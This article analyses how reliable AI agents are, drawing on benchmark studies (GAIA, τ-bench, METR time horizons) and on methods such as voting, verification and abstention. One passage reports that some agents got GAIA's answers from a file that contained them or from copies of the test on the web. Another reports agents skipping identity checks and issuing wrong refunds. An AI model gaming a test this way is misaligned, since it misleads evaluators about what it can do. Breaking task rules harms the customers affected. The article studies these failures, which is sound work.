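Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two existing tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service assistant and has to leave the booking database in the right state. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

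The researchers planned five runs of each task. Where they could, they set the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Results still varied, partly because a company's computers round numbers differently depending on what else they are processing. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions to read like a hurried user's, with typos and abbreviations, changed the format of dates and field names, and made some of the agent's tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

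To measure consistency, they took each task's success rate p over the repeated runs and averaged

(2p − 1)²

over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

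The researchers publish their scores on a website, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026 it still listed the same 15 models, so these results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or other models from the second half of the year. The table compares three of the 15, using the site's pages *Benchmark* (for GAIA), *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The GPT-5.2 scores are for the version without extended reasoning.

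| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench: consistency of outcome | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench: calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench: discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| τ-bench: runs without a rule violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| GAIA: accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
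| GAIA: consistency of outcome | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA: calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GAIA: discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GAIA: accuracy kept after rewording | 66% | 73% | 91% |

### Consistency hardly improved

Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on GAIA mainly because it nearly always failed. GPT-5.5 answered almost five times as many questions correctly, but its outcomes varied more. A score of 0.60 means that two runs of the same question end differently about a quarter of the time or slightly more. Across the 15 models, small ones were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. Weak models may also be consistent partly because they regularly fail.

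The τ-bench scores can be used to work out how many tasks had mixed results. The paper describes five runs per task, but these figures fit three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs on each of 26 tasks. Its consistency of 0.829 matches 21 tasks ending the same way all three times and five having mixed results. GPT-5.5 therefore completed 18 or 19 tasks every time and 23 or 24 at least once, so its pass^3 was about 70% and its pass@3 about 90%.

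If GPT-5.5's failures had all been random, its pass^3 would have been 50%. If it had always failed the same tasks, its pass^3 would have been 79.5%. The agent was closer to the second pattern. It completed most tasks every time, failed two or three every time, and was unpredictable on five. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 was unpredictable on six tasks and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. A difference of two tasks over two years is too small to show a trend in consistency on τ-bench.

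The agents also worked differently from run to run. They tended to use the same mix of actions but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used on a single GAIA question could vary widely. That makes their costs hard to predict and their work harder to audit.

### Calibration, violations and rewording

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. On τ-bench, much of this may just reflect higher accuracy. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every task would have scored 0.31, 0.70 and 0.90 for calibration at the three accuracies in the table, almost exactly what the models scored. On GAIA, the same agent would have scored 0.23, 0.43 and 0.73. All three models did better than that, so the newer ones do seem to estimate their chances more realistically on GAIA.

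Even if an agent's confidence is realistic on average, users can tell which answers to doubt only if it gives its failures lower confidence than its successes. This ability, called discrimination, improved on τ-bench, although the score for GPT-5.5 is based on only 16 failed runs. On GAIA it has hardly improved, and in some of the newest models it has got worse.

The clearest improvement is in following rules. GPT-4o, another language model, checked the records of the τ-bench runs for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. It found them in 50 of Claude 3 Haiku's 78 runs, but in only four of GPT-5.2's and five of GPT-5.5's. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. GPT-4o is older and weaker than the best models it checked and may have missed some of their violations, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold drop.

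Many agents still did worse when the instructions were reworded. When the questions in GAIA were put in casual language, the agent ranked first there for overall reliability fell from 68.5% accuracy to about 53%, keeping only 77% of its original score. GPT-5.5 kept 91%. Similarly, accuracy on school problems fell when they were rewritten in a way that a person would barely notice.

Agents seemed to cope much better with broken tools. Most kept nearly all of their accuracy, but the test was mild. The researchers made 20% of calls to a tool fail, and their test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. By that procedure, only

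0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of calls return an error to the agent.

### Would a more accurate agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, predictability and robustness into one overall reliability score, and conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. How small the gains look depends on how they are measured. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.70, partly because agents get credit for failing predictably, so later models had little room to improve. GPT-5.5 scored 0.89, which cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 63%, while errors fell by 74%. On GAIA, the shortfall fell by 32% and errors by 57%, so reliability lagged further behind accuracy.

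The researchers also acknowledge that two tests cover a narrow range of what agents do, and that each agent used only one set of surrounding software per test. They add that the choice of measures is partly subjective, and that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. *New Paper*, a post that introduced an earlier version of the study with 14 models, calls the findings tentative. The team has since corrected its consistency formula and closed three routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers, including a file that contained the answer to the question. Some agents had also gone directly to copies of the test on the web.

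The researchers discuss the objection that measuring reliability separately is pointless because a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from that level. The mathematics supports both points. For an agent with accuracy a, pass^5 must lie between a⁵ and a. At 90% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 59% to 90%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to repeated success. At 99.9% accuracy, the range is 99.5% to 99.9%, and the distinction between accuracy and reliability almost disappears.

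Even then, an agent's measured accuracy applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. KataGo won nearly all its games until an opponent learned to set up positions that it misjudged. Rabanser and colleagues did not test agents against anyone trying to make them fail. They point out that consistency isn't always desirable, since someone who asks for ideas will not want the same list every time.

### How errors multiply over a long task

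Many agent tasks are chains of steps in which one mistake spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. An agent that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues used the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) to argue that small late gains in accuracy can be worth a great deal. Setting pⁿ equal to one half gives

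n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

An agent with 99% accuracy on each step completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9%, that length rises to 693 steps. The improvement looks like a plateau on a test of single steps, where it is only 0.9 percentage points, but the agent can now handle tasks ten times as long. Each further nine in the march of nines that Karpathy described would lengthen those tasks about tenfold again.

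The last gains in accuracy matter more on long tasks, but they are no easier to obtain. If the error per step follows the power law from image recognition, handling tasks ten times as long can still take 100 or even 10,000 times the data.

The formula also leaves out recovery. If an agent gets 99% of steps right at first and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes before they do damage, its effective accuracy is 99.9% per step, and it would complete the 100-step task about 90% of the time.

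### Whether the errors are independent

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn, the model got one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Most of the models did the first turn almost perfectly, but larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones.

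Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to vary the share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at a later turn. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more likely the model was to make a mistake. This was also true of larger models, but not of models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Those models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 managing over 1,000.

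So the errors of models without such reasoning aren't independent. This matters less than it seems for a task that a single mistake ruins, because only the first mistake counts and no earlier one could have caused it. But it makes recovery harder, because an agent that has made one mistake is more likely to make another while trying to repair the damage. Some of the decline also occurred when the record was free of errors, and that tends to make the first mistake come sooner.

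*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks of different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of error per step fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. Accuracy per step nevertheless fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. The drop may partly reflect old errors, since a wrong balance in a ledger stays wrong at every later step.

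The task most like an agent's work required the model to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Here are the success rates for three of the larger models.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |

If the chance of error at each link were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate. Qwen's 87% at eight links would become 76% at 16, and the other two models' 67% would become 45%. All three did much worse, which suggests that the chance of error at each link rose beyond a certain length.

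Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the amount of text the model has to process, because shortening the record of earlier steps made performance decline faster. But a shorter record also removes working that the model may still need, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two causes. The study also has a single author, uses mostly older models, and is inconsistent in places. For example, the number of models at or near a perfect score on the shortest chains is eight in the text but seven in the table. The study is reasonable evidence that the simple formula can be too optimistic, but poor evidence about agents in use in late 2026.

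### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gives agents tasks that mostly involve software and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to this time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%.

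If an agent had the same chance of error in every minute of work, the two horizons would always have the same ratio,

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32,

so the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one. METR's first study of this kind, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes for 50% and 15 minutes for 80%. A constant error rate would have given 19 minutes, so the model was fairly close to the yardstick.

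Claude Opus 4.5 departed much further from a constant error rate. In December 2025 METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had published until then, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. A constant error rate would have given 93 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon but a slightly longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes. METR attributed this to Opus doing relatively well on the long tasks, which flattens its curve of success rate against task length.

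A mixture of the two agents with 90% accuracy would produce such a curve. Suppose that 16% of the tasks at every length contain something the model cannot do at all, and that it has a constant error rate on the rest. The 80% horizon would then be about 9% of the 50% horizon, which is the ratio METR found for Opus. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but it shows how a long tail of fixed failures can keep an agent unreliable on short tasks while it gets steadily better at long ones.

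METR's horizon estimates are very uncertain. Its 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20, because the collection contained few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a revised collection and raised the estimate to 320 minutes, and a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR can't properly measure the gap between the two horizons for models that strong until it has longer tasks.

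A time horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can replace a person for that long. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score most of them. Ordinary work often depends on colleagues, unwritten requirements and earlier decisions.

### Checking the results

Most people who use agents deal with unreliability by checking the work themselves. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread so widely despite their mistakes, since a programmer can reject a bad suggestion before it does harm. But checking takes time. They cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of checking, was the most common concern about AI.

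An automatic checker can choose the best of several attempts. On τ-bench, a perfect checker that picked the right run out of three would have raised GPT-5.5 from 79.5% to at most about 90%, using three times the computing. The agent would still fail the two or three tasks it never completed. The attempts would also have to run in a copy of the database, because otherwise each one could issue the customer a different refund.

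Real checkers make mistakes. Lightman and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), trained a model to judge each step of a solution to a competition mathematics problem. When the model chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, 78.2% of the chosen answers were right, compared with 69.6% when the most common answer was chosen instead. Training the checker required about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, and generating the solutions required additional computing.

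Programmers can check work more easily with automatic tests, but these miss errors that nobody thought to test for. Mittal recommends checking after every step where possible, because an error not caught early usually persists to the end of the run.

### Voting

Voting needs no separate checker, because the agent attempts the task several times and the most common answer is used. For a yes-or-no question, an agent that is right 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes would be right 97.2% of the time with three votes and 99.1% with five. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its questions would gain nothing from voting.

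In school mathematics, taking the most common answer from several attempts corrects many mistakes. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had Google's PaLM answer each GSM8K problem 40 times. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% but used about 40 times the computing. A majority vote over GPT-5.5's three τ-bench runs would have helped little, if at all. The agent completed either 19 or 21 of the 26 tasks at least twice, so voting would have given 73% or 81%, compared with 79.5% for a single run.

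Voting is most powerful when applied to single steps. Suppose that the agent answers a step repeatedly until one of two possible answers is k votes ahead. If it is right with probability p each time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of choosing the wrong answer is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k).

With p = 99% and k = 3, the error rate per step is about one in a million. Accuracy per step rises from 99% to about 99.9999%, with only slightly more than three attempts per step on average.

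In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used a method of this type with a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. With 20 discs, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made them all correctly. However, the researchers gave the model the strategy and split the puzzle into single moves, each of which depended only on the current position and one previous move. For most office work, nobody can supply such a plan in advance. The result shows that an engineer can cheaply make random errors much rarer when the rule is known and each step is simple enough for the model to get right nearly every time.

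### Abstaining

An agent can also decline tasks when its confidence is low and pass them to a person. How well this works depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. On GAIA, most of the 15 models could raise their accuracy modestly this way. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, declining low-confidence tasks worked no better than declining tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to pick out their own failures.

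GPT-5.5's confidence scores have a discrimination of 0.76 on GAIA. If the scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of the same width, declining the half of the questions it is least confident about would raise accuracy on the rest from 63% to about 81%. That gain is less than a third of a nine, and people would have to answer the declined questions themselves.
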